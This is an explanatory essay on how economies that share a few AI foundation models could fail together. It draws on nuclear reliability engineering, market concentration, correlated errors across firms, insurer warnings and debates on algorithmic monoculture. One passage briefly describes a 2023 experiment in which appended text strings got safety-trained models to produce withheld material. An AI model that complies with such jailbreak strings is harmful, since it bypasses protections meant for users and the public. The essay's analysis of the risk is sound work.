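# Common-mode failure in an economy that relies on a few AI models

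## What common-cause failure is, and how industries come to share AI systems

In a common-cause failure, several parts of a system fail from a single cause, even though they would otherwise fail independently. When the parts also fail in the same way, engineers call it a common-mode failure, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Both terms are from reliability engineering, and nuclear engineers have done much of the work on these failures. A nuclear plant has two, three or four copies of an important pump so that losing one does no harm. But a flood, a faulty batch of parts or a wrong maintenance instruction can disable every copy.

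The same problem can arise in an economy that relies on a few AI systems. Hospitals, banks, software firms and public offices now run parts of their work on foundation models, which are large AI models that a company trains once on broad data and that then go into many products and industries. A company that runs such a model and sells access to it is called a provider. Training a leading model is very expensive, so there are few leading providers, and they depend on a limited number of cloud companies and data centres. A hospital and a bank that have never dealt with each other may therefore depend on the same model or the same data centre.

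Systems that fail from a common cause need not fail in the same way. If a data centre loses power, a hospital's software may stop while a bank's switches to an older model and gives worse answers, which is a common-cause failure with two different modes. If both run on one model that accepts a certain kind of forged document as genuine, they fail in the same way, so the failure is also common-mode. Nobody may notice it for some time, because both systems appear to be working. People disagree about whether sharing AI systems makes separate industries fail together. The main reasons for doubt are competition between providers and uneven adoption of AI.

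### Why backups work, and when they do not

Suppose a plant has two pumps but needs only one, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that neither starts is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. A third pump lowers it to one in a million. This is redundancy, and each extra pump divides the risk by a hundred without any pump having to be more reliable.

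The multiplication depends on a condition that is easy to pass over. It stands in the glossary of the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Events A and B count as independent exactly when the chance that both happen equals the product of their separate chances:

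P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

In general, the probability that both pumps fail is P(A) × P(B given A), where P(A) is the probability that the first pump fails and P(B given A) is the probability that the second fails if the first has. The failures are independent if the first doesn't change the probability of the second. But if the first pump failed because weed choked a water intake that both pumps share, P(B given A) is close to 1 and the second pump adds almost no protection.

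Two pumps can each fail once in a hundred starts whether they always fail together or never do, so their individual failure rates do not show how often they fail together. Likewise, an AI service's outage rate, even if accurate, does not show how often the service is down at the same time as its rivals.

Probabilistic safety assessment estimates how likely an accident is at a nuclear plant by combining the failure probabilities of the plant's parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that most assessments completed in the preceding years had found common-cause failures to be significant contributors to the frequency of core damage. In a review of six Swedish assessments, pumps and motor-operated valves were the largest contributors. Diesel generators and batteries, which provide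 backup power when a plant's ordinary supply fails, were somewhat more important in American assessments.

### Root cause, coupling factor and defence

The paper *A cause-coupling-defense approach to common cause failures*, an overview of NRC research, divides the analysis of these failures into three parts. The root cause is the original problem. The coupling factor is something the parts share, such as a design, supplier or location, that lets one cause reach them all. The defence is anything that keeps the cause from arising or spreading.

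A case from the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia has all three. The IAEA guidance takes it from an assessment made for an NRC project. Surry's auxiliary feedwater system supplies water to carry heat away from the reactor when the main supply is lost. Electric motors drive two of its three pumps and a steam turbine drives the third, so a loss of electric power should leave one running. The analysts found that all three could still fail through steam binding, in which hot water leaks backwards through valves that should stop it and turns to steam inside the pumps. A pump full of steam cannot move water, whether a motor or a turbine drives it.

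Here the root cause is the leaking valve, and the coupling factor is the piping that connects all three pumps to the same hot water. Possible defences include tighter valves, regular checks of the pipe temperature and a procedure for venting the steam. Adding a fourth pump to the same piping would be a poor defence, even if it had a different kind of engine. The designers were thinking about power, so they varied how the pumps were powered but left them all connected to the same piping.

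The IAEA guidance similarly warns that although analysts may generally treat fully diverse components as safe from common-cause failure, they must take care with diverse components that contain identical smaller parts. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether products from different companies also contain identical parts.

The NRC manual sorts root causes into hardware faults, human errors, stresses that arise inside the plant and events outside it. Its classification of couplings carries over to AI rather well:

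- Functional couplings include shared equipment and shared inputs. Two AI products that send their requests to one cloud service have a coupling of this kind.
- Spatial couplings come from proximity. Two models on separate machines in one building can go down in the same fire.
- Human couplings come from common design, manufacture, maintenance or operating procedures. Two products built on one foundation model share its design, and whatever its makers got wrong.

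The last group is the hardest to trace because the parts may have no physical connection. Teams that never meet may still make similar mistakes. Researchers have tested this possibility by having several teams write the same program separately.

In strict nuclear usage, "common-cause failure" has a narrower meaning than in most discussion of AI outages. In the NRC manual, the shared cause of a common-cause event is normally not itself the failure of another component. If a power supply fails and two pumps stop, the analyst includes the power supply in the plant model and traces the consequences. The common-cause calculation covers the remaining dependence, which nobody has managed to model explicitly. By this definition, the loss of a cloud region on which two products visibly depend is a functional dependency, while a flaw that two models picked up from similar training data is a common-cause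 failure. The wider definition includes both and is more useful for an economy, since in both cases one event disables several industries. The distinction still matters in practice, because a firm can find a shared cloud by asking its suppliers, but no supplier has a list of the mistakes its model shares with others.

Analysts look for groups of parts that are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings, and treat them as candidates for joint failure, but similarity alone does not prove that one fault could affect them all. In a later report, the NRC cautioned that uncertainties in this modelling could in some cases lead analysts to overstate the potential for common-cause failure, which would distort decisions about risk. The same caution applies to AI. Two companies that use the same provider are candidates for joint failure, but someone still has to show what kind of fault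 would affect both.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to put numbers on shared causes is the beta-factor model. The beta factor is the share of a part's failures that come from causes which disable all its backups too. If a part fails with probability Q, the model splits Q into a shared piece, βQ, and a piece of the part's own, (1 − β)Q. Two parts are then both lost either because the shared cause strikes or because each fails for its own reasons:

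P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

If Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, one failure in ten comes from a shared cause. The shared piece of the failure probability is 0.001 and the individual piece is 0.009, so the two parts fail together with probability 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011. This is about eleven times the probability under independence, 0.0001. Once the first part has failed, the chance that the second has failed too is about 11%, compared with 1% under independence.

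More copies hardly help, because they only shrink the term that is already small.

| Copies, any one of which is enough | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

Adding a third copy removes about 7% of the remaining risk, and adding a fourth removes almost none. Halving the beta factor instead cuts the risk for two copies from 0.00108 to 0.00059. An operator who can fund only one improvement should therefore find out what the two copies have in common.

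The IAEA guidance gives 0.1 as a "presumably conservative" beta factor, meaning one that should overstate the risk rather than understate it. The value is meant for screening, a rough first pass that shows which groups of parts deserve closer study. It is a starting value for equipment such as pumps and valves, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for AI services. Two products built on the same model would have a beta factor close to 1 for faults in that model and perhaps close to 0 for faults in their own code.

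The model also oversimplifies by assuming that a part either fails alone or fails along with every other copy. In practice, a shared cause often disables only some of the copies, so a plant with four pumps may lose two or three. The IAEA recommends that analysts account for every such combination where they can, because leaving out partial losses makes accidents look rarer than they are. It prefers more general models with a separate probability for each number of parts lost. In an economy, partial failures may be the usual case, and a shared fault that stopped six out of ten industries would be a very different event from one that stopped all ten.

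Refining the formula has limited value, however. European and Scandinavian exercises, in which analysts applied different models to the same problems, led the IAEA to conclude that the choice of model is unimportant if the data are consistent. But *A cause-coupling-defense approach to common cause failures* lists deficient data among the problems that remained even for nuclear plants, where operators write up their failures and regulators collect the reports. The record for AI services is much shorter, and the first thing to check is whether outages at rival providers have ever coincided.

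### What "simultaneous" means

Under the NRC definition, a joint failure occurs when two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval. A component remains in a failed state until somebody repairs it. In practice, "simultaneous" therefore means "within the time needed for repair", and the longer the repair takes, the further apart two breakdowns can be and still count as one joint failure.

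Longer repairs greatly increase the time two industries are down together, even when their failures have no shared cause. Suppose each industry loses its main system about once in ten years of operation, for unrelated reasons. If repair takes a day, each is down for roughly one day in 3,650, and both are down together for about four minutes in a century. If repair takes two years, the systems break almost as often, but each is down for two years in every twelve, and both are down together one thirty-sixth of the time, or nearly three years in a century.

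A shared cause can also act slowly. Suppose that a foundation model has a hidden flaw, which hospitals discover in March and banks discover in September, and that each industry stops using the model when it finds the flaw. If a replacement takes a week, the hospitals will have recovered long before September and can help. If it takes three years to train new staff, rebuild old procedures and check the records that the model touched, the six-month gap makes little difference, because both industries are out of action from September on.

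A backup can also be broken without anyone knowing. A standby pump that seizes in March stays useless all spring if the next test is in June. An office's paper procedure can fail unnoticed in the same way if nobody has tried it since the people who wrote it left. It counts as failed from the day it stopped being workable.

### The layers beneath an AI product

Industries share AI systems mostly without deciding to, because they buy only the top layer of a stack. The bottom layer consists of the specialised chips that carry out the calculations. The chips sit in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and network connections. Cloud companies rent out the computing power of those data centres. Foundation models run on the rented machines, though some providers own theirs. The application, which is the program a doctor or a loan officer sees, runs on top of a model. The buyer signs a contract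 for the application and often doesn't know what is underneath.

A hypothetical hospital and bank illustrate how industries come to share AI systems. The hospital buys a program from a medical-software firm to draft discharge letters, and the bank buys one from a financial-software firm to read loan applications. The two suppliers have different owners, customers and code.

| Layer | Hospital | Bank | Shared? |
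|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Discharge letters, medical-software firm | Loan applications, financial-software firm | No |
| Foundation model | Model M | Model N, from another provider | No |
| Cloud | Cloud company C | Cloud company C | Yes |
| Data centre | Site near the capital | Site near the capital | Yes |
| Chips | One chip designer | The same chip designer | Yes |

If the cooling fails at the site near the capital, the letters and the loans stop within minutes of each other. The NRC manual would call both applications "functionally unavailable" because they lack an input from outside, though nothing in them is broken. They will work again when the site does, probably the same day. A flaw in model M, by contrast, affects only the hospital.

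Suppose the bank hears about the cooling failure and asks its supplier to move. The supplier switches to another cloud company with a different data centre, finds that model M is cheaper there and adopts it. The next cooling failure stops only the hospital. But the two organisations now share a model, so a flaw in M reaches both, and if the provider has to withdraw M, both lose it. The bank has replaced a shared risk that disrupts it for an afternoon with one that might disrupt it for much longer. Its managers, who see the same program as before, may believe that the bank has become safer. The designers at Surry made much the same mistake when they varied the engines but left the pipes in common.

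At the chip layer, sharing suppliers mainly affects how long repairs take. Chips already installed in different places seldom all stop at once, but if their designer or manufacturer cannot deliver, every data centre that needs replacements has to wait.

Some organisations depend on the stack without appearing in any such table. A building firm may use no AI, while its cement wholesaler plans every delivery with an application built on model M. This is indirect dependence, in which an organisation relies on an AI system through a supplier without using the system itself. Engineers find it laborious to search even a nuclear plant for hidden couplings, and the IAEA noted that hardly any full assessment had examined a large number of component groups in depth. An economy has far more parts than a plant, and nobody has a complete record of how they are connected.

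An economy that relies on a few AI models does have one kind of backup that three identical pumps lack. Some industries, firms and regions use little AI and may be able to keep working when the others stop. Where they also have spare capacity, they form a reserve that can lend staff, take over urgent work and keep supplies moving while the others rebuild. A builder who uses no AI is part of this reserve only if cement still arrives. The central question is therefore whether the industries that use little AI could keep working if the shared systems failed or had to be withdrawn, and whether they could help the others recover for as long as the repair took.

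## The case that shared AI models make separate industries fail together

The case for joint failure is an argument about how industries are connected, and it does not require AI to be unreliable. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. A few providers supply the foundation models that many industries use.
2. Those industries use the models for work that they cannot stop for long.
3. Some faults reach every user of a model before the first users have recovered.
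4. Too few industries, firms and regions would remain outside to keep essential work going and help the others recover.

If all four are true, a single fault could stop hospitals, banks and public offices at the same time and leave nobody with the spare capacity to restart them. A model that failed only once in thirty years could cause this if the failure reached everyone.

Today's market has a small number of model providers, and some firms already depend on the models for essential work. A flaw in a model can certainly spread to the products built on it. The argument also relies on forecasts that most firms will come to depend on the models, that a flaw will someday be serious enough to stop whole industries, and that reserves will be short when it does. Whether reserves are short depends on how far adoption has gone by the time something breaks.

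### Why there are few providers

Foundation models are expensive to train but cheap to run for each additional customer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, attribute much of the market's structure to this difference. As an invented example, say a model costs $1 billion to train and $1,000 a year to run for each customer. To recover its costs within a year, a provider with a thousand customers needs about $1 million from each, while a provider with a million customers needs only $2,000. A newcomer with an equally good model has to spend the $1 billion before it has any customers, and it loses money if it matches the larger firm's price before attracting a great many.

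Other factors also favour concentration. A company that has trained one model can produce others for different uses more cheaply than separate companies could. Data, computing power and skilled staff are scarce, and early entrants have an advantage, though they must keep spending on products and marketing. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among less capable models. The premise that many industries rely on the same few models is therefore most plausible for work that needs the best ones, since a program that drafts routine letters could run on any of many cheaper models.

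So far there is no monopoly. Vipra and Korinek estimated market shares from visits to chatbot websites in July 2023 and found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, clearly ahead. More recently, the research company Kantar surveyed 400 Greek firms with a turnover of at least €5 million on behalf of the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Among those that used generative AI, 60% used ChatGPT, 54% Microsoft's Copilot, 39% Google's Gemini and 30% Anthropic's Claude, according to InfoCom's *Υπερτριπλασιάστηκε η χρήση παραγωγικής τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ελληνικές επιχειρήσεις* (2026). Only 6% used tools they had built themselves.

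The four percentages add up to 183, so many of these firms use more than one product. This does not necessarily make them less dependent on a single model, because Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models. A firm that keeps Copilot as a backup for ChatGPT may be relying on the same model for both. The survey also counts any use, so a firm that processes all its orders with Claude counts the same as one whose staff occasionally ask it for a translation. The figures come from one fairly small country, so they cannot be treated as worldwide shares.

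The infrastructure that AI models run on is also concentrated. Three companies controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to figures from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, in cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*. In Taiwan, 88% of semiconductor plants are in areas of extreme earthquake risk, according to an analysis by Swiss Re's research institute and the London School of Economics reported in Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken*. If an earthquake damaged those plants, rival providers that buy chips from them would all have to wait for replacements.

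### Work that industries cannot stop

A shared model is dangerous only where the work that depends on it cannot wait. The Greek firms most often used AI for IT and programming (34%), back-office tasks (30%) and document processing (28%). Much of this work can wait a day, and some can wait a week. Only 12% of the firms had AI in full operation across several departments, while 33% were still trying it out in particular areas.

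Some larger organisations use AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out several steps on their own. In an IBM survey of more than 1,600 chief AI officers and executives with similar duties, 48% said that agents start and complete actions across their workflows (IT-Online, *CAIOs see where AI creates value, but don’t decide investments*, 2026). IBM sells AI products, and an organisation with a chief AI officer has probably adopted more AI than most, so the share among all firms is likely to be lower.

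One result in the same survey weakens the premise. IBM identified a group of AI officers whose organisations reported stronger results, and 96% of them said AI outputs could trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the rest. These officers were also nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect their AI without disrupting operations. If they are right, some of the heaviest users are also the best prepared. But they were judging their own work, and pausing one system is easier than coping with the loss of a model that all their systems depend on.

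Even a small model can make separate industries fail together if they depend on it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model can pose systemic risk, meaning risk to a whole market or society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this test may miss a smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a larger one that few institutions depend on.

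### How one fault reaches every user

Vipra and Korinek list systemic risks among the possible harms of concentration. These risks arise if one model, or a small set, serves much of the economy. Inherited errors, refusal of access or attacks can then harm users.

Products can inherit errors from the model they are built on. Hacker and colleagues argue that if a leading language model is biased, the bias will distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Firms often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own data, which might make the errors differ from firm to firm.

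Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in *Generative AI Governance*, tested this with hiring records from eight American firms. From 1.17 million applications, they identified about 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of the firms. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 2 on each firm's data. The copies predicted callbacks about as well as simpler statistical models did, but unlike those models, they tended to wrongly reject the same people at several firms.

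Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 was almost useless at the task and its errors were uncorrelated, so the shared errors appeared only once the model was good enough to use. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and "wrongly" here means only that the firm had in fact called the applicant back. Still, the firms' errors were correlated even though each firm had its own data and its own copy of the model.

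Customers can lose access to a model even when nothing is wrong with it. The provider may go bankrupt, obey a court order, cut off a country or decide to compete with its own customers. Vipra and Korinek are particularly concerned that a company with a leading model could extend its market power into the products built on it. They suggest that governments may need to regulate such companies like public utilities, with equal access rights for users.

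Attackers gain more from a flaw in something that everyone uses. Krishnan and colleagues compare foundation models with Windows, whose huge market share has for decades rewarded people who find its security flaws. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which Zou and colleagues added strings of text to their requests and got models to produce material that the makers had trained them to withhold. According to Krishnan and colleagues, this kind of attack exploited a weakness in all the safety-trained language models of the time, so a firm could not have escaped it by using several providers.

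A weakness shared by different providers' models would be dangerous even in a market with many providers. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report of 23 November 2026 by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, centres on this possibility. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, summarises the report's two categories of risk. Concentration risk arises when organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so that one disruption affects them all. Correlation risk arises when separate systems share data, architecture or decision logic and fail in similar ways, even without a common provider or an outage. Hacker and colleagues similarly distinguish single-model from multi-model risks. Their example of a multi-model risk is a group of financial institutions that trade as a herd when markets are under stress because their models learned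 from similar data.

An outage at a shared provider is obvious within minutes, while correlated errors may emerge only as a pattern of complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits at unrelated organisations. Researchers can measure how often rival models share errors, but the Zurich report does not include such a measurement.

Even defending against attacks can make organisations fail together. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), an account of the Zurich research, reports that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws, which pushes organisations to update the same systems at the same time. If the update is faulty, it breaks them all at once. The Zurich report's example of a shared dependency is the 2024 outage in which a bad update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices, though AI was not directly involved.

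### Why firms do not correct this themselves

A firm choosing a model compares price and quality. It has little reason to consider how many others use the same one, because much of the harm from a joint failure falls on other people. Suppose that model M fails in 1% of years and model N in 2%, independently, and that two hospitals serve one city. Each hospital is better off choosing M. If both do, they lose their systems together once every 100 years on average. If one chose N instead, this would happen only once every 5,000 years, but the hospital using N would have to accept twice as many failures of its own for the city's benefit.

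Providers do not bear the full cost either, because their contracts often limit their liability and leave the losses with the organisations that use the AI. Bolivar reports this in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, citing a white paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one model, can leave a group of firms worse off even when nothing fails. In their setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

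A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One of three candidates is outstanding, and the other two are ordinary and equally good. Each firm's recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the outstanding candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently.

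If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first gets the outstanding candidate with probability 0.6. If it picks someone else, the other firm gets the outstanding candidate with probability 0.7. Of this, 0.6 is the chance that its recruiters ranked that candidate first, and 0.1 is the chance that the only person they ranked higher has already gone. The chance that one firm or the other succeeds is therefore

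0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. Neither firm hires the outstanding candidate when the algorithm ranks that person last, which has probability 0.15, so the chance that one of them does is 0.85. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over which firm hires first.

| Method of ranking | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
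|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 recruiters | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm 1 does better with the algorithm whatever Firm 2 does. If Firm 2 keeps its recruiters, switching raises Firm 1's chance from 44% to 50.5%. If Firm 2 has already switched, Firm 1 gets 42.5% by switching too and 40.5% by keeping its recruiters. The same reasoning applies to Firm 2, so both adopt the algorithm and end up with 42.5%, when they could have had 44% by both keeping their recruiters. The algorithm is better than either team of recruiters, but by sharing it the firms lose an independent second opinion.

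Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in each must on average be better than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better, on average, when its rival used a less accurate ranking. The theorem does not imply that every more accurate algorithm does harm. In the example, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the outstanding candidate first between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm would rather keep its recruiters. Above it, both firms gain by sharing the algorithm.

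The theorem shows that firms can each choose sensibly and still lose a diversity that all of them would have preferred to keep. An AI model's popularity among careful buyers is therefore poor evidence that it is safe for all of them to share it. The theorem cannot show that separate industries will stop together, because it concerns firms competing for the same hire, which a hospital and a bank do not do, and its assumptions do not include outages.

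### Why insurers are worried

Insurance is a kind of reserve in which clients who have a good year pay for those who have a bad one. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It expects ten claims a year, and if the losses are independent, a year with more than twenty claims will occur less than once in 500 years. Now suppose instead that the losses all come from the failure of one model that every client depends on, and that the model has a 1% chance of failing in any year. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer typically goes decades without a claim and then receives 1,000 at once.

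Gallagher Re warns of losses of this kind across industries and countries. A reinsurer can balance clients in one region against clients in another because a hurricane or an earthquake hits a limited area, but a flaw in a widely used foundation model isn't confined to a region. Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics argues in the analysis with Swiss Re that if institutions use similar models that react at machine speed, a manageable shock could become systemic before anyone has time to respond.

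AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, according to Mreža's *Umjetna inteligencija je preskupa za osiguranje*. They worry less about any single large payout than about thousands of simultaneous claims. Citing reporting from August 2026, however, Cueto notes that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI and were not adding exclusions.

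These warnings are better evidence of what insurers fear than of how often it will happen. *The AI Resilience Challenge* draws on interviews with 50 people, 36 of them executives of Zurich, which commissioned the study according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. Because those 36 work for the same insurer, their views should not be counted as independent opinions. The study identifies exposures but does not measure how often systemic AI failures occur or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). It sorts risks by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread, from limited losses that ordinary policies can cover to systemic ones whose size and cause hardly anyone could determine in advance.

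Insurers have attributed few claims to AI. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that business leaders moved AI from tenth to second place in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking of risks for 2026, but that on current claims AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz Commercial, the group's business insurer, argues that claims understate the exposure, because AI's role in a loss is hard to identify and insurers may record the loss as cyber or product liability. That may be right, but one would also expect few claims if the danger were small.

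The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, working with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). It puts the wider economic damage in the trillions if insurers then withdraw cover, businesses lose their enthusiasm for AI and investors leave. Most of the harm in this scenario comes from these reactions. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance.

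### Who would be left to help

Even with an insurance payout, a hospital can resume work only if somebody can do it without the failed system. Allianz Commercial has a category, "AI-dependency loss", for cases in which a business relied on AI-driven processes and had too little to fall back on, which made an accident's effects last longer or cost more even though AI did not cause the accident. For example, a warehouse might recover from a flood in two days if its staff could plan deliveries by hand, but take two weeks if they could not.

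The same incentives that lead firms to share a model are expected to lead them to abandon such fallbacks. A manual procedure costs money every year and brings in nothing until it is needed, and 71% of the AI officers in IBM's survey believed their organisations risked falling behind competitors. A firm that keeps trained staff in reserve pays the whole cost, but other firms share the benefit if the system fails.

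Adoption can also move quickly. In the Greek survey, the share of firms using generative AI rose from 15% to 53% in a year, though 24% had not yet engaged with AI at all. Some of that 24% may depend on AI indirectly, through a supplier, and the survey did not test whether any could take on another firm's work. But the many firms that are still experimenting have probably not yet lost the ability to work without AI, so adoption would have to go much further before the economy ran out of firms that could keep working if the models failed.

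## The case that competition and uneven adoption limit the danger

Even if AI models are unreliable, sharing them may not make industries fail together. Sharing may do less harm than it appears to, and competing firms may have good reasons to stay different from one another. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues along these lines. Manish Raghavan helped to start the worry by co-authoring the theorem about recruiters and algorithms in the previous section, but he now thinks that critics of monoculture have overstated the danger.

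They study one kind of decision, mostly hiring. They deliberately take the extreme case, in which algorithms rank every candidate and humans have no say. They reason that if even this case is fairly harmless, milder forms of monoculture probably are too.

### Who goes without a job

The most prominent objection to monoculture is that it shuts people out. If every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere, whereas under polyculture another firm's algorithm might accept them.

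Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms cannot all hire the same people. Once one firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. They take the general point from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023). If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether firms share one algorithm or use different ones.

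Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C misses out in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C misses out in 12 of them: six in which Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 ranks B above C, and six in which Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 ranks A above C. Either way, C has a one in three chance of not getting a job.

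Ninety separate algorithms are less likely to share a prejudice than one is to have it, but they can still shut out a whole group, because a candidate can miss out without coming last in anyone's ranking. If ninety firms each have a different favourite, a person whom all ninety rank second gets no offer. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the risk to a group depends on which biases the algorithms have. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to shut a group out. If none does, a shared one is certain not to shut any group out, while separate ones still might by accident.

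In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models from ten providers choose between pairs of realistic but invented applicants in 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age, and counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The raw models excluded 5.6% of applicants. The figure rose to 17.3% after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. It was then 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

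Most of the increase probably came from the models agreeing about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. The argument about totals also holds, because a rival would have got the interview in place of each rejected applicant. The age gap is harder to dismiss, because all ten finished models favoured younger applicants to some degree. Older people would therefore have gained little if each employer had used a different provider.

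### Whether separate judgements choose better people

A more serious objection is that many separate judgements contain more information than one. In Peng and Garg's model, each firm has an imperfect score for each applicant and makes an offer to everyone above a cutoff. If each firm uses its own algorithm, an applicant has as many scores as there are firms and needs only one above the cutoff to get an offer. In one illustration, a weaker applicant outscores a stronger one in 25% of single assessments, but the chance that the weaker applicant has the higher best score shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows. This requires very large errors to be rare enough. A shared algorithm doesn't bring this improvement, because it makes the same mistakes however many firms use it.

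Hedden and Raghavan object that the model assumes independent errors. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, so they make many of the same mistakes. Algorithms learn from overlapping data and read the same CVs. Real polyculture therefore has a smaller advantage than the model implies.

They also point out that firms can choose their sources of advice, and that a firm can profit by finding good people whom a shared algorithm overlooks. They rely on a proof in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026). (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who wrote the earlier theorem with Raghavan.) The price of anarchy is the best total value of hires that the firms could achieve, divided by the worst total they could end up with when no firm can do better by changing only its own source of advice.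 The paper proves that this ratio is at most two, so in any such situation the firms get at least half of the best possible total.

In the stuck arrangement, some of the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement have already gone to a firm that chose earlier.

- If they account for at least half of the best total, the stuck total is at least half of the best, since the firms have hired them anyway.
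- If they account for less, most of the value lies in people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could return to the advice it would use in the best arrangement and, on average, do at least as well as hiring that person. No firm gains by switching, so together the firms must already be getting at least half.

The loss is usually much smaller. In the previous section's example, the firms did best when only one used the algorithm, which gave a 91% chance that one of them hired the outstanding candidate. Competition lowered that chance to 85%, so the ratio of the best outcome to the competitive one was about 1.07.

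A ratio close to two requires an unusual case. Suppose 99 firms hire from an enormous pool in which one candidate is worth 1, another is worth just under 0.98 and everyone else is worth nothing. One source always ranks the best candidate first but orders the rest at random. A second source always places both valuable candidates somewhere in its top 99. The firms hire both people if they all use the second source. If they all use the first, they almost certainly miss the second-best candidate, yet no firm gains by switching on its own. The firms share a source in both outcomes, so the loss comes from which source they share.

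The bound also has conditions. Firms must value candidates alike, different sources must err independently, and each source must be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. For biased sources the bound is

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²,

where 1 − δ is the lowest permitted ratio between the chance of the right order and the chance of the wrong one. If the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, δ is 0.5 and the bound rises to five. If advice can be wrong in any way at all, the worst loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. Hedden and Raghavan call the possible harm modest, which seems generous for a guarantee that allows half the value to disappear even when its conditions hold.

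The argument also requires firms to notice when being different is profitable. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people diverged when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models stayed as similar as before. A firm that leaves such choices to an AI agent may therefore miss the opportunity. The paper's own simulation of a freight market is more encouraging for the sceptics. The AI agents began in extreme agreement, but how long the effects lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than the mix of models.

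Finally, a shared system can combine many separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true abilities followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Every assessment added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same single assessment of each candidate, while in polyculture each firm had its own. In the combined system, all firms saw the average of the polyculture assessments. The simulations varied the number of firms, which either hired in turn or filled ten jobs each at the same time. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the combined system hired the best people in every case, followed closely by polyculture, with ordinary monoculture somewhat further back.

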